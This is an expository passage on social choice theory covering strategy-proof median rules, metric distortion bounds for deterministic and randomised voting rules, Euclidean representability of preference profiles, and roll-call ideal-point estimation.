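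B's gain is about 29,000 dollars, or less than 1% of the distance. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with one very distant voter in which a lie reduces the liar's distance by a factor of nearly 1.15. They also prove that this factor has no upper limit across all cases. The largest gains occur only when the other ideal points are almost on a line and the liar's is in a very particular place. In a large electorate with ideal points drawn independently from a smooth distribution, the possible gain is almost certainly below a limit that depends on the distribution. Their proof assumes at least five dimensions. Unlike the mean, the geometric median also moves only a limited distance when a minority colludes.

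The best lie moves a voter's report closer to the dimension on which the other voters are most divided. If all voters lie this way, their reports become more polarised than their real ideal points, which increases the incentive to lie again.

### The cost of truthfulness

The total distance from A, B and C to the coordinate-wise median is 7, about 3.5% more than the 6.77 for the geometric median. The extra distance comes from the need for honest reports, whereas when voters only rank candidates, it comes from missing information.

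Goel and Hann-Caruthers worked out how large the loss can be. For an odd number of voters in the plane, the worst-case ratio between the social cost of the coordinate-wise median and the lowest possible social cost is

√2 · √(n² + 1) / (n + 1).

With three voters, the total distance from the coordinate-wise median to the ideal points is at most about 1.118 times the minimum possible. This worst case occurs when the ideal points are (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is then (0, 0), with a total distance of 5, while the best policy is (0, 1), with a total of about 4.47. The worst-case ratio is about 1.20 for five voters and 1.40 for 101, and it approaches √2, or about 1.414, as the number of voters grows. For an even number of voters, choosing the lower of the two middle values on each axis gives a worst-case ratio of exactly √2.

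The limit comes from electorates with two camps of nearly equal size, at points P and Q. If the axes are at 45 degrees to the line PQ, a single outlier can decide both medians and place the outcome at a corner of the square that has PQ as its diagonal. Each voter in the camps is then about 0.71 times the distance PQ from the outcome, so two voters, one from each camp, have a total distance of about 1.41 times PQ. Their total distance from any policy on the line segment between the camps would be just PQ.

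For an odd number of voters, no deterministic, anonymous and strategy-proof rule has a lower worst-case ratio than the plain coordinate-wise median. A rule that does not respect unanimity has an unlimited ratio, because the lowest possible cost is zero when all voters share an ideal point. The remaining rules are coordinate-wise medians with n − 1 phantoms. For each, Goel and Hann-Caruthers shift or reflect the worst case above until the rule does at least as badly as the plain median.

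Choosing the axes at random reduces the worst expected loss, and the rule remains strategy-proof because no voter can gain by misreporting, whichever axes are drawn. If the axes make an angle θ with PQ, the outlier can place the outcome PQ cos θ from one camp and PQ sin θ from the other. The average of cos θ + sin θ between 0 and 90 degrees is 4/π, or about 1.27. Barak proved in 2026 that this is the worst-case expected ratio in the plane, according to Song's *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (2026).

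Song's own theorem covers groups that give more weight to large distances, by raising each distance to a power p between 1 and 2, adding them up and taking the p-th root. The worst-case expected ratio is then

(2^(2 − 1/p) / π) · ∫ (cosᵖ θ + sinᵖ θ)^(1/p) dθ, with θ running from 0 to π/2.

With random axes, the worst-case ratio rises from 4/π at p = 1 to about 1.35 at p = 1.5 and √2 at p = 2. Random axes therefore lose their advantage at p = 2, where Goel and Hann-Caruthers had shown that fixed axes also have a worst case of √2 and that no deterministic strategy-proof rule does better.

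Choosing the axes at random guards against unlucky configurations but does not help every committee. For A, B and C, the expected social cost is about 7.01, slightly more than the 7 from taking separate medians for roads and parks. Song leaves open whether some other randomised strategy-proof rule has a better worst case.

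## Choosing a candidate when only rankings are known

Coordinate-wise medians require voters to report their ideal points, but an election ballot records at most a ranking. A ranking shows that a voter is closer to one candidate than to another, but not by how much. Metric distortion measures how much worse the choice of candidate can be without this information.

In the metric model, voters and candidates are points in a space where distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. The space may be a line or a plane, but it need not have coordinates. A voting rule must choose a winner from the rankings alone, and the best candidate is the one with the smallest total distance to the voters. The rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the winner's total distance to the best candidate's, over all rankings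 and all distances that could have produced them. If the rule picks a lottery over the candidates, the expected total distance replaces the winner's total distance. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006, and Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl applied it to metric spaces in 2015.

### Two voters and two candidates

Suppose candidate a stands at 0 on a line and candidate b at 2, and one voter prefers a while the other prefers b. If the first voter is at 0 and the second is just past the midpoint, a has a social cost of about 1 and b about 3. If the first voter is instead just short of the midpoint and the second is at 2, the costs are reversed. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a deterministic rule must elect the same candidate in both, and in one of them that candidate has about three times the social cost of the other. No deterministic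 rule can therefore guarantee a distortion below 3, even on a line.

If a lottery elects a with probability p, its expected cost is 3 − 2p in the first case and 1 + 2p in the second. At least one of these is 2 or more, so no lottery can guarantee less than 2. A fair coin toss gives exactly 2 in both cases.

A Condorcet winner never does worse than 3. Let w be the Condorcet winner, o the candidate with the lowest social cost, and D the distance between them. Each voter v who prefers w to o satisfies d(v, w) ≤ d(v, o), so

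D ≤ d(v, w) + d(v, o) ≤ 2d(v, o).

Every such voter is thus at least D/2 from o. They make up at least half of the electorate, so the social cost of o is at least nD/4. Electing w instead of o puts none of these voters farther from the winner and puts each of the others at most D farther, which adds at most nD/2 in total. This is at most twice the social cost of o, so the social cost of w is at most three times that of o. More generally, if a share s of the voters prefers w to o, the ratio is at most 2/s − 1, which is 2 for a two-thirds majority.

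### From five to three

Elections with no Condorcet winner are harder. Copeland's rule elects the candidate who beats the most others, and this candidate is always in the uncovered set. Applying the argument above twice, through an intermediate candidate, would give a bound of 9, but Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl showed that the rule's distortion is 5. They conjectured that some deterministic rule has a distortion of 3 and suggested one, but that rule was later shown to have a distortion of at least 5.

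Common rules do worse. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) reports that the distortion of instant-runoff voting grows without limit as the number of candidates rises, though no faster than logarithmically. In 2019 Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang found a rule with a distortion of 2 + √5, or about 4.24. Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved the conjecture in 2020.

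Their proof pairs voters with one another. Suppose a candidate c has the following property: we can assign each voter v a partner u, using every voter exactly once as a partner, so that v likes c at least as much as u's first choice, t. Then for the best candidate o,

d(v, c) ≤ d(v, t) ≤ d(v, o) + d(o, u) + d(u, t) ≤ d(v, o) + 2d(u, o),

where the last step holds because u is at least as close to t as to o. Adding this up over all voters gives a social cost for c of at most three times that of o. The difficult part was to show that such a candidate always exists.

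### Plurality Veto

In 2022 Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe found a simple way to choose such a candidate. Under their rule, Plurality Veto, each candidate starts with one point for each voter who ranks them first. The voters then take turns, and each removes one point from the candidate they like least among those who still have points. The candidate who loses the last point wins.

Suppose there are five voters. Voters 1 and 2 rank Left, Centre, Right; voter 3 ranks Centre, Left, Right; and voters 4 and 5 rank Right, Centre, Left.

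| Veto by | Candidate vetoed | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Voter 1 | Right | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | Right | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | Left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 4 | Left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 5 | Centre | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Centre wins, whereas instant runoff would eliminate Centre first and elect Left. Each point comes from one voter's first choice, so for the proof we can pair the voter who removes a point with the voter who supplied it. The winner still has points when each veto is cast, so the vetoing voter must like the winner at least as much as the candidate they veto.

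The winner can depend on the order of the voters, which is a weakness. If voter 3 goes first, followed by voters 1, 2, 4 and 5, Left wins. The guarantee of 3 holds for either winner, but the rule does not treat voters equally. Kizilkaya and Kempe fixed this in 2023 with a version in which all voters reduce the scores continuously and at the same time. With this version, Right's score in the example runs out first, then Left's, and Centre wins.

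### Drawing the winner at random

The simplest lottery is random dictatorship, which elects the first choice of a randomly chosen voter. By the inequality above, the expected distance from a voter v to the winner is at most d(v, o) plus 2/n times the sum of the other voters' distances to o. Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, thus find a distortion of 3 − 2/n, which is only slightly below 3 in a large electorate. They also show that the bound falls when voters are much closer to their first choice than to their second. The bound is 2 − 2/n when a committee elects one of its own members, because each member is at zero distance from themselves.

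For years nobody could find a lottery that beat 3 by a fixed amount. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, explain that earlier results had ruled out most of the obvious designs. A lottery cannot beat 3 by a fixed amount if it elects only candidates who are some voter's first choice, or if it uses only the number of voters who prefer each candidate to each other candidate. Meanwhile, Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan had proved that no lottery can guarantee less than about 2.1126, which disproved a conjecture that 2 was achievable.

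The breakthrough came from combining two lotteries with different weaknesses. The first, the maximal lottery, dates from the 1960s. It is the equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each name a candidate and a randomly chosen voter decides which of the two wins. It always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, and it gives each candidate in a three-way cycle an equal chance. Its distortion is 3 in the worst case, but it comes close to that only when nearly half of the voters are clustered around the best candidate. In that case, any candidate who beats another by a wide margin must have support within the cluster, so they cannot be much further from the best candidate than the one they beat. Charikar and colleagues designed the second lottery to exploit this, and a mixture of the two has a distortion of at most 2.753.

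This record stood until August 2026, when Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, and Ye (2026), in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, independently reduced it to 2.5 with the same rule. The rule uses the maximal lottery or a veto lottery with equal probability. The veto lottery runs the continuous version of Plurality Veto, then elects each candidate with probability proportional to their average score during the process, rather than always choosing the last survivor.

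The proof bounds how far each lottery's cost exceeds the lowest social cost. For each distance t, let r be the share of voters who rank some candidate above another who is closer to the best candidate by more than t. In the worst-case metrics, adding up r over all values of t gives twice the lowest cost. Each lottery's excess is also a sum over t. Each term is at most the smaller of r and 1/2 for the maximal lottery, and at most r² for the veto lottery. The average of these two limits never exceeds 3r/4, so an equal mix of the lotteries has an excess of at most 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 times the lowest cost, and a distortion of at most 2.5. Ye also proves that no other way of weighting the two lotteries, or the stages of the veto process, gives a better guarantee.

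### Stable lotteries

The latest improvements replace the mixture with a change to the maximal lottery's game. One player, the defender, now draws k candidates independently from a lottery, and the other names a single challenger. The challenger wins if a randomly chosen voter prefers them to all k draws. The defender's best lottery is called a stable k-lottery, and against it no challenger wins with a probability above 1/(k + 1). The election's winner is one draw from this lottery. With k = 1 it is the maximal lottery, and as k grows it approaches random dictatorship.

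If we draw three candidates from a stable 2-lottery and let a random voter choose among them, each candidate is also chosen with the same probability as in the lottery. For the five voters above, this condition gives Left 28%, Centre 52% and Right 20%. For example, Right is chosen if one of the two Right voters decides and at least one of the three draws is Right (probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.8³) = 0.1952), or if another voter decides and all three draws are Right (probability 0.6 × 0.2³ = 0.0048), for a total of 20%.

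| Lottery | Left | Centre | Right | Distortion in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 20% | 40% | 3 |
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3 |
| Half maximal, half veto | 19.3% | 67.4% | 13.3% | 2.5 |
| Stable 2-lottery | 28% | 52% | 20% | 7/3 |

The last figure comes from *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026), which bounds the expected distance to the lottery's winner voter by voter. This fails for a voter very close to the best candidate, because almost any other winner is much farther away by comparison. But such a voter gains a lot from choosing among three draws instead of accepting one. Because the lottery reproduces itself, these gains average to zero over the electorate, so the proof can use them to offset the difficult cases.

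Other versions of the game achieve still lower distortion. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, makes the number of draws random, choosing among 1, 2, 9 and 10 with fixed probabilities. He obtained the proofs using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, guiding it and checking its work. He also shows that no fixed probabilities, over any numbers of draws, can guarantee a distortion of 2.136 or less.

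Cai and colleagues generalise the game. If a voter prefers the challenger to a single draw with probability q, the voter prefers the challenger to all k draws with probability q^k. They replace q^k with other increasing functions of q and reach a distortion of 2.1248. (The first version of their paper gave 2.137, which some later work cites.) The main ideas of their analysis also came from GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra. The best possible guarantee for this family of rules is about 2.1247, so closing the gap to the lower bound of 2.1126 will require either a different kind of lottery or a stronger lower bound.

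### Lotteries over a few candidates

A lottery's distortion guarantee holds only on average, and voters may object to a rule that could elect almost anyone. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2026) partly address this objection in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*. They prove that any candidate a maximal lottery can elect has a total distance to the voters at most 4 + √17 (about 8.12) times that of the best candidate. They also prove that a uniform draw from a short published list, whose length does not depend on the size of the election, can achieve distortion below 3. Jia and Peng (2026) showed in *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting* that a list of 164 entries is enough.

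*Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, November 2026) reduced the number of candidates to two, the smallest possible, provided that the two may have unequal probabilities. It is not known whether a fair coin toss between two candidates is always enough. The improvement over distortion 3 is minute. To bring its reciprocal down to 1, we would have to take the natural logarithm more than 4,000 times in succession.

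The result is more useful when one candidate is popular. If a share f of the voters ranks the same candidate first, a lottery between that candidate and a second one has a distortion of at most

3 − 2f²/(1 − f + f²).

This is 2.85 when f is a quarter and 7/3 when f is a half. No lottery over two candidates can guarantee less than 7/3, because in some elections, for every pair of candidates, there is a third whom nearly two thirds of the voters prefer to both.

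### On a line and with several seats

Restricting voters and candidates to a line does not help deterministic rules, since the example with two voters already fits on one. But it does help lotteries. With only two candidates, suppose that shares s and 1 − s of the voters prefer a and b, and that we elect them with probabilities proportional to s² and (1 − s)². If b is better, a costs at most 2/s − 1 times as much, so the expected ratio is at most

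1 + 2s(1 − s)/(s² + (1 − s)²),

which never exceeds 2. This holds in any metric space. On a line, social cost rises with distance from the median on each side, so the best candidate is one of the median's two neighbours, and the choice is essentially between two candidates again. Anshelevich and Postl use this kind of lottery to reach a distortion of 2 for any number of candidates on a line. Michal Feldman, Amos Fiat and Iddan Golomb independently found another lottery that does so and also gives voters no reason to lie.

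When several candidates win, the achievable distortion depends on how we measure a voter's distance from the committee. If we add up the distances to all the winners, repeatedly applying a deterministic rule with a distortion of 3 gives a committee whose distortion is also at most 3. On a line, *Distortion of Multi-Winner Elections on the Line Metric* (Babashah, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) improves this bound to 1 + √2, or about 2.41, for two seats and 7/3 for three, and proves that neither can be lower. The paper's rule first elects the median voter's favourite, then gives preference to candidates on the other side of the median.

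If a voter instead cares only about the nearest winner, rankings may not contain enough information. Suppose there are three seats, and four voters stand where candidates a, b, c and d stand, respectively. The first two voters rank a and b on top, and the other two rank c and d on top. These rankings are possible if a and b stand at the same point while c and d are apart, and also in the reverse case. In the first case, a rule that leaves out d puts the fourth voter some distance from the nearest winner, whereas leaving out a or b would have put every voter at distance zero. There is a case like this whichever candidate the rule leaves out, so the rule's distortion is unlimited.

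### When no metric underlies the preferences

Any set of rankings is consistent with voters and candidates lying in some metric space. If there are m candidates, each voter's distance to their j-th choice is 1 + j/m, and all other distances between distinct points are 2, then every distance lies between 1 and 2 and the triangle inequality holds. The metric assumption therefore restricts the strength of preferences but not their order. Determining whether the rankings fit into a plane or another low-dimensional space is harder.

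Requiring costs to be distances in a metric space limits how bad a choice based on rankings can be. Suppose one voter slightly prefers a to b while another's livelihood depends on b. If costs could be any numbers, electing a could be a thousand times worse than electing b. In a metric space, a voter who is nearly indifferent must be at least about half the distance between a and b from each candidate, and electing a instead of b can increase the second voter's cost by at most the distance between a and b. Because the first voter bears a cost whichever candidate wins, the total cost of electing a is at most three times that of electing b. This bound fails if losses are quadratic in distance, as in the example on the line, where the costs become 1 and 5.

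Without a metric, researchers often assume that each voter's utilities sum to one, so that everyone counts equally. Anshelevich and colleagues report that the best distortion then grows with the square of the number of candidates for deterministic rules, and with the square root of that number for rules that use lotteries. A guarantee of 3 or 2.1248 is therefore of little use for judging an election in which some voters care far more than others for reasons that distance cannot represent.

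Cai and colleagues, in their paper on stable rules, defend the metric framework on different grounds. A rule with low distortion must perform well in every metric space that fits the rankings, so the guarantee is mainly evidence that the rule behaves sensibly. Some of that evidence holds even when preferences don't come from distances. Under Plurality Veto, voters can be matched one-to-one with first-choice votes so that each voter likes the winner at least as much as the candidate named in the matched vote. If two candidates are drawn from a stable 2-lottery, the probability that a random voter prefers any given challenger to both is at most one third.

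## Which rankings can be represented by distances

Any set of rankings can be represented by distances in some metric space, but only some can be represented on a line or a plane. Researchers usually observe how people rank or vote, not where their ideal points are, so it helps to know which rankings a low-dimensional model rules out. A profile, meaning the list of all voters' rankings of a finite set of candidates, is d-Euclidean if we can place the voters and candidates in d-dimensional space so that every voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. The smallest d for which this is possible is the profile's Euclidean dimension.

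### Unfolding a line

The psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced the one-dimensional problem in 1950 and returned to it in a 1964 book. We can picture the candidates as marks along a string. If we pick up the string at a voter's ideal point, the two halves hang side by side, and the candidates appear from top to bottom in the voter's order of preference. Each ranking is thus a folded copy of the line, and Coombs called the task of recovering the line from several such copies "unfolding".

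A ranking can constrain the distances between alternatives even though it contains no numbers. Suppose four road budgets lie on a line in the order a, b, c, d, and a member ranks them b, c, d, a. The member's ideal point is closer to b than to c, so it lies below the midpoint of b and c. It is also closer to d than to a, so it lies above the midpoint of a and d. So a + d < b + c, which means that c and d are closer together than a and b.

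A member who ranks the budgets c, b, a, d would imply the opposite. Both rankings are single-peaked, yet no placement of the four budgets in this order is consistent with both. If a third member ranks them a, b, c, d, no other order works either, so distances on a line cannot represent all three rankings.

Condorcet's cycle cannot be represented on a line, because majorities cannot cycle there. The rankings of (0, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 2) by members A, B and C represent it in a plane, so its Euclidean dimension is 2.

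### How many dimensions are enough

Bogomolnaia and Laslier proved in *Euclidean preferences* (2004; journal version 2007) that any profile with n voters and m candidates can be represented in at most min(n, m − 1) dimensions. They use one construction for the bound n and another for m − 1.

Any set of rankings of m candidates can be represented in m − 1 dimensions. To show this, we start with m dimensions, one for each candidate, and place each candidate at 1 on its own axis and at 0 on the others. The squared distance from a voter at p to candidate j is then |p|² + 1 − 2pⱼ, so the voter ranks the candidates from the largest coordinate of p to the smallest, and we can produce any ranking by choosing the coordinates. The candidates all lie on the flat surface where the coordinates add up to 1. We can move every voter onto this surface without changing their ranking by adding the same amount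 to each of their coordinates, so m − 1 dimensions are enough. Three candidates form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.

Rankings by n voters can be represented in n dimensions by giving each voter an axis. A candidate's coordinate on that axis is minus the candidate's place in the voter's ranking, and the voter is far out on the positive side. *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* (Zeitlin and Coupette, 2025) illustrates this with two voters and five candidates. The voter at (10, 0) ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, e, and the voter at (0, 10) ranks them b, d, e, a, c.

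| Candidate | Position | Squared distance from (10, 0) | Squared distance from (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (−1, −4) | 137 | 197 |
| b | (−2, −1) | 145 | 125 |
| c | (−3, −5) | 194 | 234 |
| d | (−4, −2) | 200 | 160 |
| e | (−5, −3) | 234 | 194 |

Both columns give the right order. The further out a voter is, the more each step down the ranking adds to the squared distance, while the contribution of the other axis stays the same. With the voters at 11 instead of 10, each step adds at least 25 and the other axis can offset at most 24, so the construction works for any two rankings of five candidates.

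Some profiles need almost this many dimensions. Elkind and colleagues describe a longer Condorcet cycle, in which m voters rank m candidates in the same circular order but each starts with a different candidate. Bogomolnaia and Laslier showed that it does not fit in m − 2 dimensions. One way to see this is that any m points xⱼ in m − 2 dimensions have weights λⱼ, not all zero, such that Σλⱼ = 0 and Σλⱼxⱼ = 0. For a voter at p, all the terms that contain p cancel, which leaves

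Σ λⱼ|p − xⱼ|² = Σ λⱼ|xⱼ|².

The weighted sum on the left is therefore the same for every voter. Because the weights add up to zero, there is a starting point on the circle from which their running total never falls below zero. For the voter whose ranking starts there, the positive weights fall mainly on nearer candidates, so the sum is negative. From another starting point the running total never rises above zero, so that voter's sum is positive, which contradicts the sum being the same for every voter.

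The bound min(n, m − 1) is therefore exact when there are at least as many voters as candidates. With fewer voters than candidates, the smallest number of dimensions that suffices for every profile is n − 1 or n. For example, n − 1 dimensions are always enough for n + 1 candidates, but not for 2ⁿ.

Some rankings of eight candidates by three voters cannot be represented by distances in the plane. Suppose all three voters rank candidate o fifth, and a different group of one, two or three voters prefers each of the other seven candidates to o. If voters and candidates are points in the plane, the circle centered on a voter and passing through o contains exactly the candidates that voter prefers to o. The seven candidates must therefore lie in seven different regions, each inside at least one circle. But three circles that share a point divide the plane into at most seven regions, and one of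 these is outside all the circles, which leaves only six.

Bulteau and Chen (2022), in *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences*, found that with three voters, eight is the smallest number of candidates for which some profiles cannot be represented in the plane. Their program found positions for all 12,693,241 profiles that they needed to check with seven candidates. It placed the voters at random and then added the candidates one by one. Each voter's ranking confines a new candidate to a ring around that voter, so the program chose a point where the three rings overlapped, and started again if there was none. For four voters in three dimensions, the smallest number of candidates for which a representation can fail to exist is unknown, but it lies between 6 and 16.

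### What ties change

These results assume that voters rank the candidates without ties. Bogomolnaia and Laslier also considered voters who may be indifferent, and required such a voter to be equally far from the tied candidates. With ties allowed, the bound min(n, m − 1) is exact for all n and m. Suppose one voter is indifferent between three candidates and another ranks them a, b, c. The second voter's ranking requires the candidates to be at three different points, but a line has only two points at any given distance from the first voter. These two voters therefore need a plane, although any two strict rankings of three candidates can be represented on a line.

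In *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2016), Dominik Peters uses a looser definition, under which a voter's tie places no condition on the distances. He warns against a third version, which lets a voter who is equally far from two candidates rank them in either order. Under that version every profile fits in a plane, because we can put all the voters at one point and all the candidates on a circle around it. Statistical programs that search for the best-fitting positions often move towards such solutions.

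### What a plane leaves out

Once the candidates have fixed positions, the bisectors between them divide the space into regions, and all the voters in a region share a ranking. The number of regions limits how many different rankings can occur. In a plane, m candidates have m(m − 1)/2 bisectors. The three bisectors for any three candidates meet at a single point, and two bisectors that involve four different candidates usually cross on their own. Counting the regions gives at most

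1 + C(m, 2) + 2C(m, 3) + 3C(m, 4),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m candidates. For four candidates this is 1 + 6 + 8 + 3 = 18 of the 24 possible rankings. If one candidate stands inside the triangle formed by the other three, the missing six are those that put this candidate last, since the farthest candidate from any voter is always at a corner.

Joseph Bennett and William Hays found the general formula in 1960. In d dimensions, the maximum is the sum of s(m, j) for j from m − d to m. Here s(m, j) is a Stirling number of the first kind, the number of ways to seat m people at j identical round tables with no table empty.

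| Dimensions | 4 candidates | 6 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 16 | 46 |
| 2 | 18 | 101 | 916 |
| 3 | 24 | 326 | 10,366 |
| No restriction | 24 | 720 | 3,628,800 |

For comparison, single-peakedness on a given line allows 512 rankings of ten candidates, so it accounts for most of the restriction in the one-dimensional model. Measuring distance the same way on both sides of the ideal point reduces the number further, to 46.

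If voters chose their rankings at random, a plane could almost never represent them all. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2022) gives a lower bound on the probability that a random profile does not fit in a plane, by counting only profiles that contain one of the longer Condorcet cycles. With 100 voters and ten candidates, at least 99.7% of random profiles do not fit. The paper applies the result to recommender systems, which often represent users and items as points. But real preferences are far from random, so whether a plane suits them is an empirical question.

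### Recognising a profile on a line

In 1994, Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne published a fast three-step method for deciding whether a given profile fits on a line.

The first step is to order the voters. If a profile fits on a line, then for any two candidates, the voters on each side of their midpoint prefer the candidate on that side. So as we move along the line from voter to voter, each pair of candidates changes places in the rankings at most once. Elkind and colleagues show that if all the rankings differ, only one order of the voters has this property, apart from its reverse.

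The algorithm then finds a suitable order for the candidates and finally looks for actual positions. If candidate a is to the left of b, a voter at p prefers a exactly when 2p < a + b. All these conditions are linear in the unknown positions, so a linear program can find a solution or prove that there is none.

The last step is necessary because the two orders may exist when the positions do not. Elkind and colleagues give an example with candidates a to f from left to right and three voters, whose ideal points are p, q and s. Their rankings require

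a + e < 2p < b + c,
c + d < 2q < a + f,
b + f < 2s < d + e.

Adding the three inequalities gives a + b + c + d + e + f on both sides, so the sum would have to be smaller than itself. No example with fewer voters or fewer candidates exists.

### Why a plane is harder

In a plane, a voter at p prefers x to y when 2p·(y − x) < |y|² − |x|². If we know the candidates' positions, this condition is linear in p, and we can check it with linear programming. If we have to find those positions too, the condition contains products of unknowns, and linear programming no longer works.

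Peters shows that for any fixed number of dimensions that is two or more, the recognition problem is complete for the class ∃ℝ, named after the existential theory of the reals. This class consists of the problems that we can quickly translate into the question of whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. A problem in the class is complete if we can also quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. The class contains all of NP, the problems whose solutions we can check quickly, and probably some harder ones.

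His proof starts from a problem about lines that was already known to be complete. The problem is to decide, given a list of patterns such as "left of line 1, right of line 2, right of line 3", whether we can draw lines so that every pattern occurs somewhere. Peters turns each line into a pair of candidates whose bisector is that line, and each pattern into a voter. Every voter ranks the first pair above the second, the second above the third and so on, and orders the candidates within each pair by the side of the line given in the pattern. If the lines exist, we can put the two candidates of each pair very far apart on opposite sides of their line, with later pairs further away, and the distances produce the right rankings. Conversely, if some positions fit the rankings, the bisectors of the pairs are the lines we need.

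Some preference profiles can be represented in the plane only with coordinates whose number of binary digits grows exponentially with the number of voters and candidates, so no algorithm can write those coordinates down quickly. For profiles that can be represented on a line, coordinates of moderate length are always enough.

We also cannot recognise these profiles by checking for a finite list of forbidden patterns, although two such patterns are enough to characterise single-peaked profiles. For any number M, there is a profile with more than M candidates that does not fit in a plane but would fit if we removed any one candidate, so a list of patterns with at most M candidates each would miss it. Peters proves the same for every higher dimension, and Jiehua Chen, Kirk Pruhs and Gerhard Woeginger had already proved it for a line. All of Peters's counterexamples are single-peaked, so preferences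 can follow a single left–right order and still not fit in a plane with Euclidean distances.

### Testing real rankings

Deciding whether a profile fits in a plane is hard in the worst case, but typical profiles may be easier. Peters ran a general-purpose solver on some profiles from PrefLib, an online library of preference data used to test voting algorithms. Within an hour per profile, it decided only the trivial ones with three candidates. In 2023 Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová, in *Algorithmic Recognition of 2-Euclidean Preferences*, did much better with a method designed for the plane. They showed that 91.5% of PrefLib's 7,741 files of complete rankings do not fit in a plane and that about 4% do, leaving 343 undecided.

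Their program first runs two tests that can rule the profile out. It checks whether any subset of the candidates has more distinct rankings than the formula allows, and it compares the rankings of every four candidates with the three largest collections of rankings that can occur together, apart from renaming the candidates. (For five candidates, Escoffier and colleagues found 543 such collections, and for six about 230,000, which they think is far from all of them.) If neither test rules the profile out, the program places the candidates at random, lists the rankings that can occur, and repeats this until the list includes every ballot or time runs out.

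Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of undecided files to 60 in *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences*. Their most effective test uses the convex hull of the voters, the smallest convex region that contains all their ideal points. If only one voter prefers a to b, the bisector between a and b separates this voter from everyone else, so the voter must be at a corner of the hull. If two such corner voters are the only ones who prefer some c to some e, a line separates them from the rest, so they must be neighbouring corners. A corner has only two neighbours, so if the rankings force a voter to be next to three others, the profile does not fit in a plane. It also does not fit if the forced neighbours form a closed loop and some voter outside the loop must also be at a corner.

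This test alone rules out 7,128 profiles, usually in a fraction of a second, but it cannot prove that a profile fits. For example, the Condorcet cycle with four voters and four candidates passes because the four voters form a single loop, but it needs three dimensions. For the remaining profiles, Dvořák and colleagues search for the pattern with three voters and eight candidates, and use two optimisation programs, one to show that a profile does not fit and the other to find positions. They also remove candidates who make no difference, such as one whom everybody ranks last, since we can always place that candidate very far away.

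Together, the methods classify 7,300 of 7,743 files as impossible to represent by distances in a plane and 383 as possible. Sixteen of the 60 unresolved files have only three voters but at least 100 candidates.

These figures are less informative about politics than the word "election" suggests, because a single collection of sports seasons supplies 3,979 of the files, and others contain cycling results, Formula 1 seasons and Spotify charts. A perfect fit is also a strict requirement, since one unusual ballot can make a profile fail. For the profiles with five candidates, Escoffier and colleagues found positions in the plane that reproduce the rankings of at least 87% of voters on average.

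### Other ways to measure distance

The same questions arise if voters measure distance differently. The p-norm of a vector is

(Σ |xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

which gives Euclidean distance for p = 2 and city-block distance, the sum of the differences on each issue, for p = 1. As p grows without limit, only the largest difference counts.

Zeitlin and Coupette prove that min(n, m − 1) dimensions are enough for every p-norm. For p above 1, they can use Bogomolnaia and Laslier's constructions, but the voters must be placed further and further out on their axes as p approaches 1. With two voters and five candidates, a distance of about 11 guarantees the right rankings when p = 2. This distance rises to about 45 when p = 1.5 and about 2.9 million when p = 1.1. At p = 1, no distance is large enough, because each step down the ranking adds exactly 1 however far away the voter is. Chen and colleagues found a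 different construction for this case in 2022.

Zeitlin and Coupette conjecture that min(n, m − 1) dimensions suffice for any number of voters and any norm. A norm is any measure of length that obeys the triangle inequality, is zero only for the zero vector, and doubles when the vector doubles. They prove that two voters fit in a plane under every norm. Their proof places the candidates one at a time, from the first voter's best to worst, and shows that there is always a point further from the first voter than all the earlier candidates and in the ring around the second voter that matches the new candidate's place in that voter's ranking. With a third voter, the rings may not overlap where they need to, so the method fails.

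Two distances can have the same upper bound and still fit different profiles. Every profile with three voters and seven candidates fits in a plane under Euclidean distance, but some with three voters and six candidates do not fit under city-block distance. Recognizing which profiles fit is probably easier with city-block distance, however. Peters shows that the problem is then in NP for any fixed number of dimensions, because once we guess the order of all the voters and candidates along each axis, a linear program can find their positions. The same holds when distance is the largest difference along any axis.

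## Estimating ideal points and testing the model on real votes

Few collections of real rankings fit exactly on a plane, so researchers who apply the spatial model to politics allow for errors. Their main data are roll-call votes, in which a legislature records which members voted yes and which voted no. Researchers look for the ideal points and policy positions that best account for the votes, since the record contains neither.

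### From votes to positions

Suppose that policy x is in force and a bill would replace it with y. With quadratic loss, the change reduces the loss of a member with ideal point p by

|p − x|² − |p − y|² = 2p·(y − x) + |x|² − |y|².

The term |p|² cancels, so the gain is linear in the ideal point. If the committee of A (0, 0), B (4, 0) and C (0, 3) votes on replacing (0, 1) with (2, 0), the gain is −3 for A, 13 for B and −9 for C.

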